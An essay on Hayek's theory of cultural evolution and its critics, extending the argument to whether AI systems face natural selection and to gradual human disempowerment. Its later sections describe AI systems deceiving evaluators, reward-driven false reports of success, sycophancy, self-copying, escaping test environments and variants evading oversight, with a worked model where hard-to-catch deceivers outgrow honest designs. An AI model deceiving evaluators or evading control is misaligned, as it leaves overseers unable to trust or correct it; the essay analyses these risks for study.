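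He asks how a fast-growing group A could replace a slower-growing group B. A might win a war and force its rules on B. But the more populous side doesn't always win, and market societies have no obvious military advantage, because armies run on orders, not exchange. A country with a badly run planned economy can still have an efficient army. Hayek mentions in passing that the greater military strength of commercial peoples often sped up their expansion, and he may be right about recent centuries, when wealth bought better weapons. But then market rules spread through conquest because they produced the wealth to buy weapons, and a poorer society that spent more of its income on weapons would have had the same advantage.

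A's growth could also harm B without a war. If A farms and B hunts, A's growing population encloses more land and B runs out of game. Sugden finds it just as easy to imagine A's growth helping B. If B's economy depends on hiring migrant workers from A, A's growth makes labor cheaper and allows B to grow too.

Rules can also spread by copying, even if no group grows. In Sugden's example, the people of A live by enterprise and trade, while the people of B farm and fish for themselves. A few B-people start trading with A and do better than their neighbors, who imitate them, and B's self-sufficiency breaks down. Trade would spread this way even if the extra demand for fish eventually drove the fish to extinction, leaving B's land and waters able to support fewer people than before.

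For example, suppose B is a village of 100 people who each get 10 a year. Anyone who trades gets 2 more than those who don't, however many others are trading. But each trader adds to the catch, which thins the fish stocks and reduces what everyone gets by 0.05 a year. The first trader gets 11.95. Once 99 people trade, the last holdout gets 5.05 and can raise that to 7 by joining them, so everyone ends up with 7 instead of 10. If the damage were 0.01 per trader, they would all end up with 11. In both cases everyone ends up trading, because each person gains by switching, but the villagers are better off than before only if the damage per trader is below 0.02.

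It is Vanberg's free-rider problem turned around, since trade in this village pays the individual and harms the group.

The comparison with viruses goes a little too far, though, because people choose to trade, expecting to gain, while nobody chooses to catch a virus. Sugden himself explains the rise of markets by assuming that individuals gravitate toward behavior that serves their interests, and that a market transaction benefits the parties to it, whatever it does to others. So a rule that spreads by choice has some connection to human interests, but only to those of the person choosing, as that person sees them at the time. That leaves out the neighbors and anyone who will want fish in thirty years.

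### Whitman's catalog of failures

Hayek's critics often accuse him of thinking that whatever has evolved must be for the best, a view they call Panglossian after Dr. Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*. Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, replies that Hayek never claimed optimal results, and cites his disclaimers from several books. Whitman also argues that an evolutionary theory doesn't imply optimal results, because evolution doesn't produce them even in biology. Reaching an optimum would take unlimited time and an unchanging environment, but species lag behind their changing surroundings, and each new trait changes those surroundings further.

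Whitman describes how biological evolution falls short and looks for parallels in society. He offers the social examples as suggestions and says that proving any one of them would take its own article.

Traits can outlast their usefulness. The human appendix does little and sometimes has to be removed. Whitman takes his social example from Hayek, who argues that the morals of sharing suited small bands but survive in people's attempts to apply them to a whole society. A socialist would be unlikely to accept that these morals are outdated, because such judgments depend heavily on one's economic views. Useful traits can also be missing. One species of gannet lays a single egg at a time, though it could raise two chicks. Hayek likewise calls existing property institutions "hardly perfect" and expects them to need further steps.

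Harmful traits can hitchhike on useful ones. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a harmful gene can spread because its neighbor is useful. Religions similarly combine many beliefs and practices. If a religion sustains habits that help its followers, its false beliefs about nature can survive too, even if those beliefs hold back science.

Chance also removes traits, especially in small populations. Surnames don't help anyone survive, but in isolated villages in New England and Wales, some disappeared because a few people happened to die without passing them on. Whitman admits that the example is trivial, but adds that if selection works on whole groups, chance matters more as groups become larger and fewer. If the entire world is one community, there is only one group.

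Finally, a society can lock itself into an inferior rule. Once everyone follows a rule for coordinating with others, a person who switches alone gains nothing, so a better rule may never spread. Hayek noticed something like this in case law, which he called a sort of one-way street because judges who have followed a line of precedent for a long way often can't turn back when its results prove clearly undesirable. Whitman warns against assuming that lock-in is common. Economists' favorite example is the QWERTY keyboard, but he thinks later research showed that the claim of its inferiority was unfounded.

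Lock-in is a problem for Hayek's advice to reform one rule at a time. If a much better system exists but every small step toward it makes matters worse, only a large change can reach it. Whitman accepts that evolutionary arguments alone can't rule out such changes. He thinks Hayek needs both economics to show that a particular alternative would fail and a warning that people know far too little about distant alternatives to pick the right one.

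Denis (2002), in *Was Hayek a Panglossian evolutionary theorist?*, objects that Whitman answers the wrong charge. In debates about evolution, the Panglossian error originally meant the belief that selection favors whatever is good for the group. Denis partly relies on treating all group selection of this kind as a fallacy, which later research on cultural groups has made less tenable. He is more convincing when he reads Hayek's disclaimers in context. Hayek admits that some evolved rules are bad, but he attributes this to coercive interference with the process. He calls for economic analysis to show how spontaneous rules promote survival, and never asks whether they do. Denis concludes that Hayek allowed criticism of details but put the process itself beyond criticism.

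Hayek's remark about case law fits this reading less well, since judges can reach a dead end without any tyrant interfering. But Denis seems largely right about *The Fatal Conceit*. If so, Whitman's catalog is more a correction of Hayek than a defense, because outdated, hitchhiking, accidental and locked-in rules can all survive without coercion.

### Two filters

More importantly, Whitman divides cultural selection into two filters. In psychological selection, people adopt or reject rules and ideas depending on whether they find them useful, plausible, attractive or easy to imitate. In environmental selection, rules are filtered by their effects on the survival and growth of the people who follow them. Genes face only environmental selection, but a cultural rule must pass psychological selection first, since it can't affect anyone's survival until someone adopts it. Its effects may then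 change people's circumstances and therefore their later choices.

The filters can work against each other. Whitman takes his example from Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, two pioneers of the mathematical study of cultural evolution. Birth rates in Europe fell after industrialization. If daughters had learned their attitude to family size only from their mothers, women who wanted many children would have left more daughters who also wanted many, and the preference for small families would have dwindled wherever parents could afford to raise more children. That preference spread, so women must have learned it from one another and from older people other than their mothers.

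Environmental selection might still have eliminated the habit of having fewer children if its followers had died out. But better food and sanitation kept Europe's population growing, so the habit survived. Someone suggested to Whitman that ordinary costs and benefits explain why people had fewer children. He replied that children had become easier and cheaper to keep alive, so by purely biological standards people should have had more of them. Parents must have had fewer because children interfered with other things they wanted.

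This example is a problem for the population criterion, under which small families count as a failure even though they were presumably what the women themselves wanted.

Whitman also uses the two filters to explain how markets could evolve. A market passes on information about what individuals like, which would be pointless if selection favored only the survival of groups. Customers' tastes matter because customers decide what to buy, whether or not the purchase helps their group multiply. Hayek's two themes fit together better if selection depends partly on people's wishes, but Hayek plays this down when he writes that our wishes are largely irrelevant.

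Psychological selection doesn't guarantee welfare either. People adopt ideas because they are catchy or because everyone else has adopted them, and Whitman expects instinctive imitation to matter as much as calculation. Correct calculation can still lead to a bad result, as it does in the fishing village, where every trader calculates correctly. People's choices reveal something about what is good for them, but how much depends on what they can see and what alternatives they have.

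### More lives and better lives

Hayek writes that if the market order prevailed because it helped groups to multiply, then reckoning in market prices is "a calculation in terms of lives". He has in mind decisions such as how much to spend on making a road safe, when the same money could save more people elsewhere. Counting lives is a reasonable way to compare two ways of preventing deaths, but it is much less clear that it can show which of two societies is better to live in.

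Two hypothetical islands have the same amount of farmland. On one, the custom is to have small families, and 500 people grow 1,000 sacks of grain a year, or 2 each. On the other, the custom is to have large families, and 900 people grow 1,080 sacks, or 1.2 each. The population criterion favors large families. If the islands fight and the larger population wins, that custom will spread. If people can compare the islands and choose for themselves, small families will probably spread, as they did in Europe.

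Hayek would reply that specialization might make the more crowded island the richer one too. This has often happened in commercial societies, and where it does, the conflict disappears. But the reply fails where land or water is the limit. In Hayek's example of a falling average, nobody became poorer. On the second island, everyone has less than anyone on the first, but 400 more people are alive. Whether that makes up for the smaller rations is a moral question that a war between the islands wouldn't settle.

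In August 1982, the American economist James Buchanan and a small group met Hayek in the Austrian Alps to discuss early drafts of the book. In *Hayek and the Forces of History*, his contribution to the 1989 symposium, Buchanan recalls that some of them sensed a potential flaw in treating population size itself as the criterion of evolutionary success. He praises the published version for leaving this out. That praise is generous, since Hayek still argues in the book that which system of rules will dominate depends on how many people each keeps alive.

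Others doubt that market societies would even pass the population test. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* argues that market-liberal morality has maladaptive tendencies and is too weak to create adaptive groups, and that Hayek underestimated the evolutionary importance of tribal goals. In *More Fatal Conceits*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that, by Hayek's account, cultural evolution also produced governments that hinder trade, and that it seems to have produced the socialist movement as well. He asks why we shouldn't then conclude that the mixture of markets and government we are drifting toward is the most adaptive one. He answers that Hayek really relies on economic theory and the observed link between capitalism and wealth, and fears the fall of capitalism mainly because it would cause suffering. This seems right, and it means that Hayek judges the results of evolution by their effects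 on people when it matters most.

### Four conditions

None of this shows that selection generally harms people. Peasants did get richer, and people copied many things that were worth copying. The useful question is when selection tends to serve the people who live under its results. None of the authors above lists the conditions, so the following list combines Sugden's and Whitman's arguments with Hayek's remark that competition needs rules against force.

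1. **People do the choosing.** Selection takes account of what people want only if people's decisions help to determine which rules spread. This comes from Whitman's psychological filter.
2. **Institutions need people.** An order that depends on people as workers, customers or members has to keep them alive and reasonably willing. This comes from Sugden's hunters and migrant workers, since the growth of one group harms the other if they compete for land and helps it if one hires the other.
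3. **Harm shows in time, and in some groups before all.** People can reject a harmful rule only if they notice the harm while they can still change course, and it helps a great deal if somebody nearby is living under a different rule. This comes from the fishing village.
4. **Enforced rules block gains from force and fraud.** A voluntary exchange is good evidence of benefit to both sides, but robbery isn't, and neither is a sale to someone who has been deceived. This comes from Hayek's remark and from Sugden's case of conquest.

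Even if all four conditions hold, the rules that spread only tend to serve the people who follow them. Lock-in or bad luck can still leave a society with an inferior rule.

The best case for letting people choose is Hayek's evidence from migration to slums, from the Manchester that Friedrich Engels described to the shanty towns of the Third World. Hayek says people went there because they heard rumors of paid work that had saved other poor people, not because kindly employers or wise neighbors led them. The migrants knew what they were leaving, so their decision to move is better evidence than observers' disgust at the slums.

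But the last holdout in the fishing village also chose to trade, and was still worse off than before trade began. If landlords had already fenced off the commons, a peasant's move to Manchester shows only that the city was better than what was left of the countryside. Hayek claims that in the modern cases the countryside usually gained from the growth of the cities too. If he is right, the migrants' choices are strong evidence that they benefited.

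Manchester's factories needed workers. Hayek observes that a capitalist who could employ others for his own purposes could also feed them, which served both sides. Even conquerors who had destroyed a people's elite often learned later, sometimes to their regret, that they had to adopt local practices to enjoy their benefits.

The fate of many Native Americans is a contrasting case. Hayek cites the American historian James Sullivan, who wrote in 1795 that European colonists had displaced them and that five hundred people could now prosper where one hunter had barely survived. By the population criterion, the colonists' order was a great success. But farmers wanted the hunters' land and had much less use for their labor, so its success did nothing to ensure that the hunters would share in it. The colonists could have paid for access to the land, as Hayek suggests, but only an enforced title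 would have obliged them to.

Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they are free to refuse. Planters needed slaves, so they had a reason to keep them alive and working, but no reason to let them leave.

Communism is the clearest modern test of whether people notice harm in time. Hayek wrote in 1988 that it was declining mainly in the countries that had tried it, where it had disappointed people's hopes, and that it lived on among Western intellectuals and the poor of the Third World, who had not experienced it. But the British political philosopher John Gray, in *Evolutionary Functionalism*, another contribution to the 1989 symposium, thought that the vast populations of communist states could subsist "perhaps indefinitely" as parasites on the remaining market economies. Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell that year, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

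Hayek was right about the direction, but communist countries lost out through psychological selection rather than by failing to multiply. Their people could see how others lived, and many wanted the same. This selection worked because some countries had kept their markets. It still took about seventy years in Russia, and an enormous number of people died in the process.

Elsewhere it might have taken far longer. The German economist Ulrich Witt argues in *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, also from the symposium, that where all the competing groups are weak, rulers can impose rules that leave most people much worse off, and such rules can last for "hundreds and thousands of years". Witt therefore wants people to evaluate rules by reasoning, so that they can avoid the hard test of group selection. Hanson thinks the protection societies get from comparison with one another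 has been shrinking anyway. He argues that over the last few centuries the large-scale features of our culture have become less varied, selection on them has weakened, and both culture and its surroundings have changed faster. As societies become more alike, they can learn less from each other's mistakes.

Hayek and Gray disagree about why some religions triumphed. Hayek says that many founders of religions opposed property and the family, but that only religions supporting both have survived. He takes this as evidence that the surviving faiths helped their followers multiply. Gray replies that dominant faiths typically triumphed and lasted because they captured state power. Christianity partly fits both accounts, since it grew for about three centuries before Roman emperors adopted it and backed it with their laws. Its early growth is some evidence of what converts found in it. Its later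 dominance is much weaker evidence, because when people face penalties for leaving a religion, their staying doesn't show that it serves them.

A rule's success is better evidence that it benefits the people who follow it when something prevents people from winning by violence or deception. Usually a state with courts and police does this, but, as Hayek admitted, rulers have often used the same power to keep old rules and block new ones. Buchanan and Vanberg therefore argue that people should deliberately choose the framework of rules and let spontaneous order work within it.

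## Are AI systems subject to natural selection?

In Hayek's account, people follow the rules that selection acts on, pass them on and live with the results. AI systems complicate this account because companies copy, alter and discard the systems themselves, and some systems now help build their successors. If this is natural selection, AI systems could acquire traits that nobody chose and that may or may not serve people. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about this since 2023, though they now agree on more than the tone of the dispute suggests.

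### The case for selfish machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the argument that the others respond to. His *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection in any medium, which are essentially the same as variation, transmission and selective retention in cultural evolution.

AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions for natural selection. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so developers build many different systems. Developers usually start from an earlier system, and when they train one from scratch, they still reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked before. Customers then adopt some systems more than others. Web browsers already evolve this way. Chrome added features that people liked, Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft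 eventually replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

The worrying part of the argument is its second premise, that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. Hendrycks calls a system's behavior selfish if it helps spread the system's own information (whatever later systems inherit from it), often at the expense of others. This doesn't require intent. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs leaves more cubs of his own, whether or not he means to. By this standard, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless has behaved selfishly, and so has a chatbot that says "ouch!" and makes its owner reluctant to switch it off. Even a system that sacrifices itself for similar systems counts as selfish, because they carry much of the same information.

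He expects AI systems to spread more easily if they are useful, merely appear useful, or are hard to switch off. Suppose one company forbids its AI agent to break the law, while a competitor only forbids its agent to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will generally earn more, and other companies will copy it. Companies will also drop human checks that slow them down, especially if the checks have found nothing wrong for months.

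The technical definition of "selfish" makes the second premise easy to defend, perhaps too easy. If "selfish" means little more than "good at spreading", selection favors selfishness almost by definition, because selection favors whatever spreads. But an honest and useful system can spread too. To conclude that the most successful systems will deceive people and take power from them, we need to know what the people choosing between systems want and how much they can see of how those systems behave.

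### Dogs and Darwinian spaces

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs also meet them, since they vary, inherit temperament and differ in how many puppies they leave, but many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems meet that definition, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI chose to build it, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that competed with other models. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, though. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while fully controlling which ones it copied.

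Boudry and Friederich support the comparison with the idea of a "Darwinian space", from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. He treats Lewontin's conditions as a minimum. Populations that meet them can still differ in many other ways, each of which is a dimension of the space. The dimensions include how accurately offspring copy their parents, how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck, and whether small changes in design usually make small differences to success. Populations near one corner of the space are textbook cases of natural selection. Most computer viruses are far from that corner, because they copy themselves but don't vary.

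Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from blind natural selection. Developers borrow freely from one another, so lines of descent merge. They often make large, planned changes, whereas organisms mostly change through small, random ones. Most importantly, intelligent agents choose which variants survive. The usual argument that natural selection produces selfishness is based on organisms that evolved without such agents. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions of natural selection, by using a minimal one to show that AI systems evolve and then predicting their traits as if selection were blind.

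This seems right about the inference, though borrowing is weaker support than the other two points. Like Steele's fleas, a training trick that raises a model's test scores can spread from company to company whether or not it makes the model better for anyone.

In an appendix, Hendrycks had already rejected the distinction between natural and artificial selection. He argues that the people nominally in control mostly choose what competition makes them choose. A developer who selects a riskier model to keep up with rivals is carrying out natural selection, and by that standard nearly all industrial AI development is natural selection.

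Boudry and Friederich reply that competition and greater safety have often gone together. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. Pan Am went bankrupt after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed its poor security and led to expensive settlements. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. They admit that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has many uses and its makers understand little of how it works inside. But breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, though they occasionally produced poisonous potatoes.

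The airline example depends on the fact that passengers care about crashes because they are on the plane. Someone who buys an AI agent to negotiate contracts or write advertisements has much less reason to avoid one that misleads other people. So competition can select for safety, but customers' choices will mainly protect customers, and only from the harms they can recognize.

### Breeders, ecosystems and escape

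In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They separate two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, or domesticated selection, humans set the criteria and control which AI systems get copied. In the ecosystem scenario, or wild selection, AI systems spread without human control of their copying. Selection then comes from the environment, and whatever copies itself best becomes common.

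The standard example of the second is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry lists parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races among the results of such experiments. Tierra runs safely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. But these strategies don't require high intelligence, since very simple programs developed them.

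Müller and colleagues think that even breeders can lose control, for two reasons. First, imperfect control over AI systems should favor those that get around it, just as an antibiotic that kills most but not all bacteria gives a huge advantage to those that resist it. Second, farmers bred animals for milk or meat, which made the animals no better at escaping, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets humans control other species. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's own institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the team therefore wants complete central human control over AI reproduction.

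On the second point, Boudry cites chess programs. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now easily beat every grandmaster, but nobody finds them harder to control. This shows that an ability can grow enormously without any tendency toward disobedience. It shows less about systems that can understand and persuade people, because chess programs were never selected for seeming trustworthy.

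In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each lineage gets. He proves that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's success beyond what its real capability contributes, selection favors both capability and deception.

In a made-up example, people test four designs and multiply each one's computing power by its score in every round. Each design earns 10 or 11 points for real capability, plus half a point if it deceives the evaluators.

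| Design | Score | Share at the start | Share after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, less capable | 10 | 25% | 4% |
| Deceptive, less capable | 10.5 | 25% | 10% |
| Honest, more capable | 11 | 25% | 25% |
| Deceptive, more capable | 11.5 | 25% | 61% |

The evaluators wanted more capable designs, and these now run on 86 percent of the computing power. But deceptive designs, which nobody wanted, run on 71 percent of it.

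If the evaluators also catch and scrap some of the deceptive systems in every round, they need to catch only about 5 percent of them for honest designs to outgrow equally capable deceptive ones. This supports Boudry and Friederich, because it suggests that moderately competent breeders can breed deception out. But if the evaluators catch 10 percent of ordinary deceivers and only 2 percent of a new variant, the variant's effective score is 11.5 × 0.98, or about 11.3. That beats the honest design's 11, so the testing eliminates ordinary deceivers but still lets the variant that is hardest to catch outgrow the honest design.

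Imperfect control selects for escape only if someone or something produces a variant that evades the test, later systems inherit the ability, and evading the test works better than honesty. Bacteria meet the first condition because there are so many of them. There are at most a few hundred major AI models, but training tries out an enormous number of small differences in behavior, so it would be unwise to assume that evasive variants will never appear.

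Harris suggests basing reproduction on performance in well-defined tasks instead of human judgment, which a system might manipulate. That would help where the task measures what people want. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a case where it doesn't, in which an agent generates variants of itself and keeps the best according to a flawed evaluation. In this model, trying more variants only makes things worse, because the agent reaches the wrong behavior sooner while its measured performance keeps improving.

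### The exchange of July 2026

In a *PNAS* commentary condensed from his essay, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be very dangerous, but thought the original paper exaggerated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) begin with the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that when the possible damage includes the collapse of human society, regulators should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

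Müller and colleagues also argue that evaluators can only judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by their outward behavior, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Deception gives a system leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to copy itself with heritable variation. In experiments they cite, AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. The researchers acknowledge that this copying didn't result from evolution, but think it could lead to wild selection. During 2026, AI agents have also got out of test environments and broken into outside systems.

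An AI system that copies itself once in an experiment has shown that it can reproduce, which is one requirement for natural selection in the wild. The copies would also have to keep running without human help, buy or steal computing power, and differ in ways that their own copies inherit.

In his rejoinder in *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the precautionary principle takes account of a technology's dangers but not of the harm done by going without it. He blames the principle for deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. He accepts a narrower version for truly catastrophic and irreversible risks, which covers much of what his opponents worry about. On judging AI systems by their behavior, he points out that dog breeders have always relied on behavior alone.

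Dog breeders, though, could recover from their mistakes. An aggressive litter caused some bites, and the breeder tried again with different parents. If an AI system's rare failures are catastrophic, its developers may not get another try, so the long record of successful dog breeding is less reassuring about AI than it looks.

The disagreement about policy is small. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, but he expects some to get loose eventually, by accident or through malice. He thinks well-behaved AI systems would then have to hunt them down. He compares this to the struggle between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

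### Does deception need something to gain?

The deepest disagreement in the exchange is about what deception is. In biology, Boudry says, an organism deceives when it sends false information that benefits its own survival or reproduction. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving birds, but moths that fool birds leave more copies of their genes. Boudry argues that deployed language models are different because fooling people doesn't affect whether a model is copied. A model writes deceptive text because it learned from text written by people, much as it will write love letters without being in love. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that face pressure to survive.

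This works well for many of the best-known examples. If a tester invents a story about a rogue AI and the model continues the story by lying, the lie may have no effect on which models people train or copy next. In that case, the lie would not be selfish, even by Hendrycks's broad definition.

But the moth test leads to a different conclusion for training. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If a false report of success gets a high score, the adjustment makes false reports more likely, and later versions inherit the adjusted parameters. This is the kind of feedback loop Boudry asks for. Like the moth, the model needn't care about its future for this to happen. Drexler's observation even supports this conclusion, since a model's parameters are roughly analogous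 to a moth's genes.

An AI model can deceive because it imitates liars or because its training rewards lying. A model that only imitates liars should improve when its developers train it on better examples and penalize the lies. But if training rewards lying, the lying will keep coming back in new forms until the developers fix the scoring.

Neither kind amounts to a general drive for self-preservation. Boudry and Friederich note that a model which hides its selfish aims to avoid correction must already have them, so such deception can't explain where selfishness came from. A Darwinian route would need many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, with no effective response from developers. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. Harris's result gives one partial reason, since deception can build up where evaluators reward it without noticing. But his deceptive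 systems only have to be good at pleasing evaluators and don't have to care about survival.

### How companies select models today

Current AI systems are mostly domesticated, as Boudry says, but their selection is less careful than that word suggests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had not intended this, but it had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in training, and it concluded that this had probably contributed. Both sides can cite the episode, since it shows an unwanted trait spreading through human approval and developers then selecting against it.

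AI systems seem to differ most from organisms in how they are copied. A company that runs a model on its own servers makes thousands of identical copies, so selection can't act among them. In the terms of the Price equation, all the variation lies between models and none within them. A free-riding copy can't spread at the expense of the others, because it has no differences to pass on. Agents that keep memories or rewrite their own instructions reintroduce some variation, but people still decide whether to copy those changes to other agents.

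Developers also use evolutionary methods deliberately. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model modify them, and tests the new versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that humans chose the tests, which involve fixing software bugs and solving programming problems. An agent's scores on these tests largely determine whether it leaves descendants.

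Customers pay for deployed models by subscription or by the amount of text they process, and a developer whose model sells well can afford to run more copies and train successors. A model that persuades customers its work is good therefore helps its line continue, even if the work is bad. This makes Boudry's claim that nothing about a deployed model's propagation depends on deception too strong. The effect is weak, however, because a single conversation hardly affects a company's revenue, and customers who discover bad work can leave.

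Developers can retire a hosted model by switching off every copy at once, which no dog breeder could do with a breed. Customers have some influence over that decision. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. Hendrycks had predicted that people would resist the removal of charming systems. The model didn't try to save itself, and OpenAI kept the power to retire it, but a trait that users found lovable prolonged its use.

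Developers have much less control over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They can't recall a released model, and other people can modify and redistribute it without asking. Still, a person normally decides to run each copy and pays for the electricity. If everyone lost interest in a model, it would stop spreading.

### Many breeders and no plan

If people breed AI systems, the results might seem designed. They would be if one company bred every system to its own specification, and Hayek's argument would then not apply to them. The company might not understand how its models worked, just as the researchers who bred hens in groups didn't need to know which genes mattered. But it would have chosen the goal, and a model's survival would show only that the model did well on the company's tests.

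In practice, AI systems have many breeders. Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues' objection that a firm may select for docility while downstream platforms select for engagement or for evading filters, and hostile users select for skill at attacking others. He replies that this "decentralized multi-breeder scenario" is still not blind selection. He says it was the historical norm, since thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old breeds through separate decisions, often without meaning to change the breed. Darwin called the unintended part of this "unconscious selection", and used it in *On the Origin of Species* to lead readers from deliberate breeding to natural selection.

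Hayek's argument depends on whether anyone planned the overall outcome. The barterers and moneylenders in his history each knew what they wanted, but none of them intended to create the market order. Similarly, a company picks the cheapest agent that can do its bookkeeping, a teenager picks the most entertaining companion, and a hobbyist modifies an open-weight model to refuse fewer requests. Each of them selects deliberately, as in domestication. Together they help determine which kinds of AI systems become common, but no one decides on the mix. This fits Adam Ferguson's description of things that result from human action but not from human design.

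Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can produce outcomes nobody intended. But Boudry thinks a population with many selectors is less likely to converge on one type, such as a selfish and domineering one. His example is dogs, which people bred in many different directions.

Variety among breeders protects people only from traits that some breeders want and others don't. Dogs vary greatly in size and coat, but nearly all are tamer than wolves because almost every owner wanted a dog that wouldn't bite the family. Most buyers of AI agents likewise want capable, cheap agents that need little supervision. An agent that asks for permission forty times a day is safer but very annoying, so an office manager can sensibly switch to one that asks twice. If most managers do the same, they will unintentionally breed AI systems to act without asking.

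Other shared preferences work in the opposite direction. Customers want obedient systems, and regulators and developers want to avoid scandals. Boudry cites the argument that competition between companies has pushed them toward better alignment, meaning systems that more reliably do what people intend. Reasoning alone can't settle which preferences will have the stronger effect, but experiments with competing agents provide some evidence. Selection among the organizations that use AI adds a further pressure.

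It is also hard to say at what point selection by many breeders becomes selection by none. If a company lets an agent modify itself and start new copies, subject to a monthly review, but the reviewer approves everything, the company controls reproduction only on paper. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without measurable thresholds. It proposes that they assess the ability of the whole system around a model to evolve, as well as the model's own capabilities.

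When many people choose which AI systems spread, a system's popularity is evidence that it suited those who chose it. This is Whitman's psychological selection, and it meets the first of the four conditions, that people do the choosing. But Hayek's presumption depends on group selection over many generations, and no group of people has yet grown or declined over generations because of the AI systems it picked. So, roughly as with any popular product, people who rely on a popular AI system have some reason to trust their own experience of it but hardly any reason to treat its popularity as inherited wisdom.

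Even this modest evidence depends on AI systems continuing to need human approval. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model humans and AI systems as two populations that affect each other's growth. Selection can favor AI behavior that helps people, even when helping slows a system's copying at first, because people reward the systems that help them. This advantage can disappear if people can't tell which systems are helping them, or if AI systems become able to grow without human support.

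## What would selection favor among institutions that no longer need people?

Selection also acts on the organizations that use AI systems. A company that replaces its accountants with software may grow faster than one that keeps them, and the same could be true of a ministry or an army. Competition among organizations has served people partly because every organization needed people, and this need is the second of the four conditions. If AI can do the work instead, it isn't obvious what else would keep the most successful organizations useful to the people who live among them.

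### The gradual disempowerment argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies because machines become the more competitive choice in nearly every role people now fill. This could happen without the sudden seizure of power that most stories of AI catastrophe involve.

Their argument begins with why institutions treat people as well as they do. Laws and elections are part of the reason, but a firm also has to pay its workers enough to keep them, and a government that lives on income tax does better if its citizens are healthy and educated. Armies need soldiers who will obey, and film studios need audiences. Nobody has to design or enforce these pressures, because an institution that neglects people badly enough runs short of something it needs.

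AI then supplies substitutes for people. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes what Kulveit and colleagues expect. In the economy, AI systems replace workers and later business decision-makers. In culture, large amounts of AI-generated material appear and may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, an efficient AI-run bureaucracy governs with little need for citizens to take part.

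Each decision to replace people with AI makes sense to whoever takes it. An owner who keeps human managers out of principle loses business to competitors who use cheaper and better AI managers. As people contribute less, they also have less to withhold, so their wishes have less influence. The changes reinforce one another. Firms that earn their money from AI can spend it on lobbying and persuasion, and a government that depends on those firms for revenue has good reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible.

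Competition could favor AI-run institutions, in which AI systems make most of the decisions, over institutions that wait for people to decide. This could happen even if developers bred perfectly obedient models and no AI system was selfish or deceptive. By Hayek's population criterion, an economy that grew while its human population shrank would be a failure, but it could still outgrow its rivals once growth no longer required human labor.

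### Two institutions

Suppose two institutions each start with an output of 100. The generous one spends 40 percent of its output on people, through wages, schools and clinics, and the frugal one spends 20 percent. As long as people do the work, the spending pays for itself, and the generous institution's output grows by a factor of 1.1 every round while the frugal one's stays level. Once AI does the work, the same spending is only a cost, so the frugal institution's output grows by a factor of 1.1 every round while the generous one's stays level.

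| | Start | After 20 rounds, if spending on people raises output | After 20 rounds, if it is only a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the generous institution | 100 | 673 | 100 |
| Output of the frugal institution | 100 | 100 | 673 |
| Total spent on people | 60 | 289 | 175 |
| Share of all output spent on people | 30% | 37% | 23% |

The average changes because one institution comes to make up most of the economy. Neither institution changes its policy, so in the Price equation the whole change is a between-group effect.

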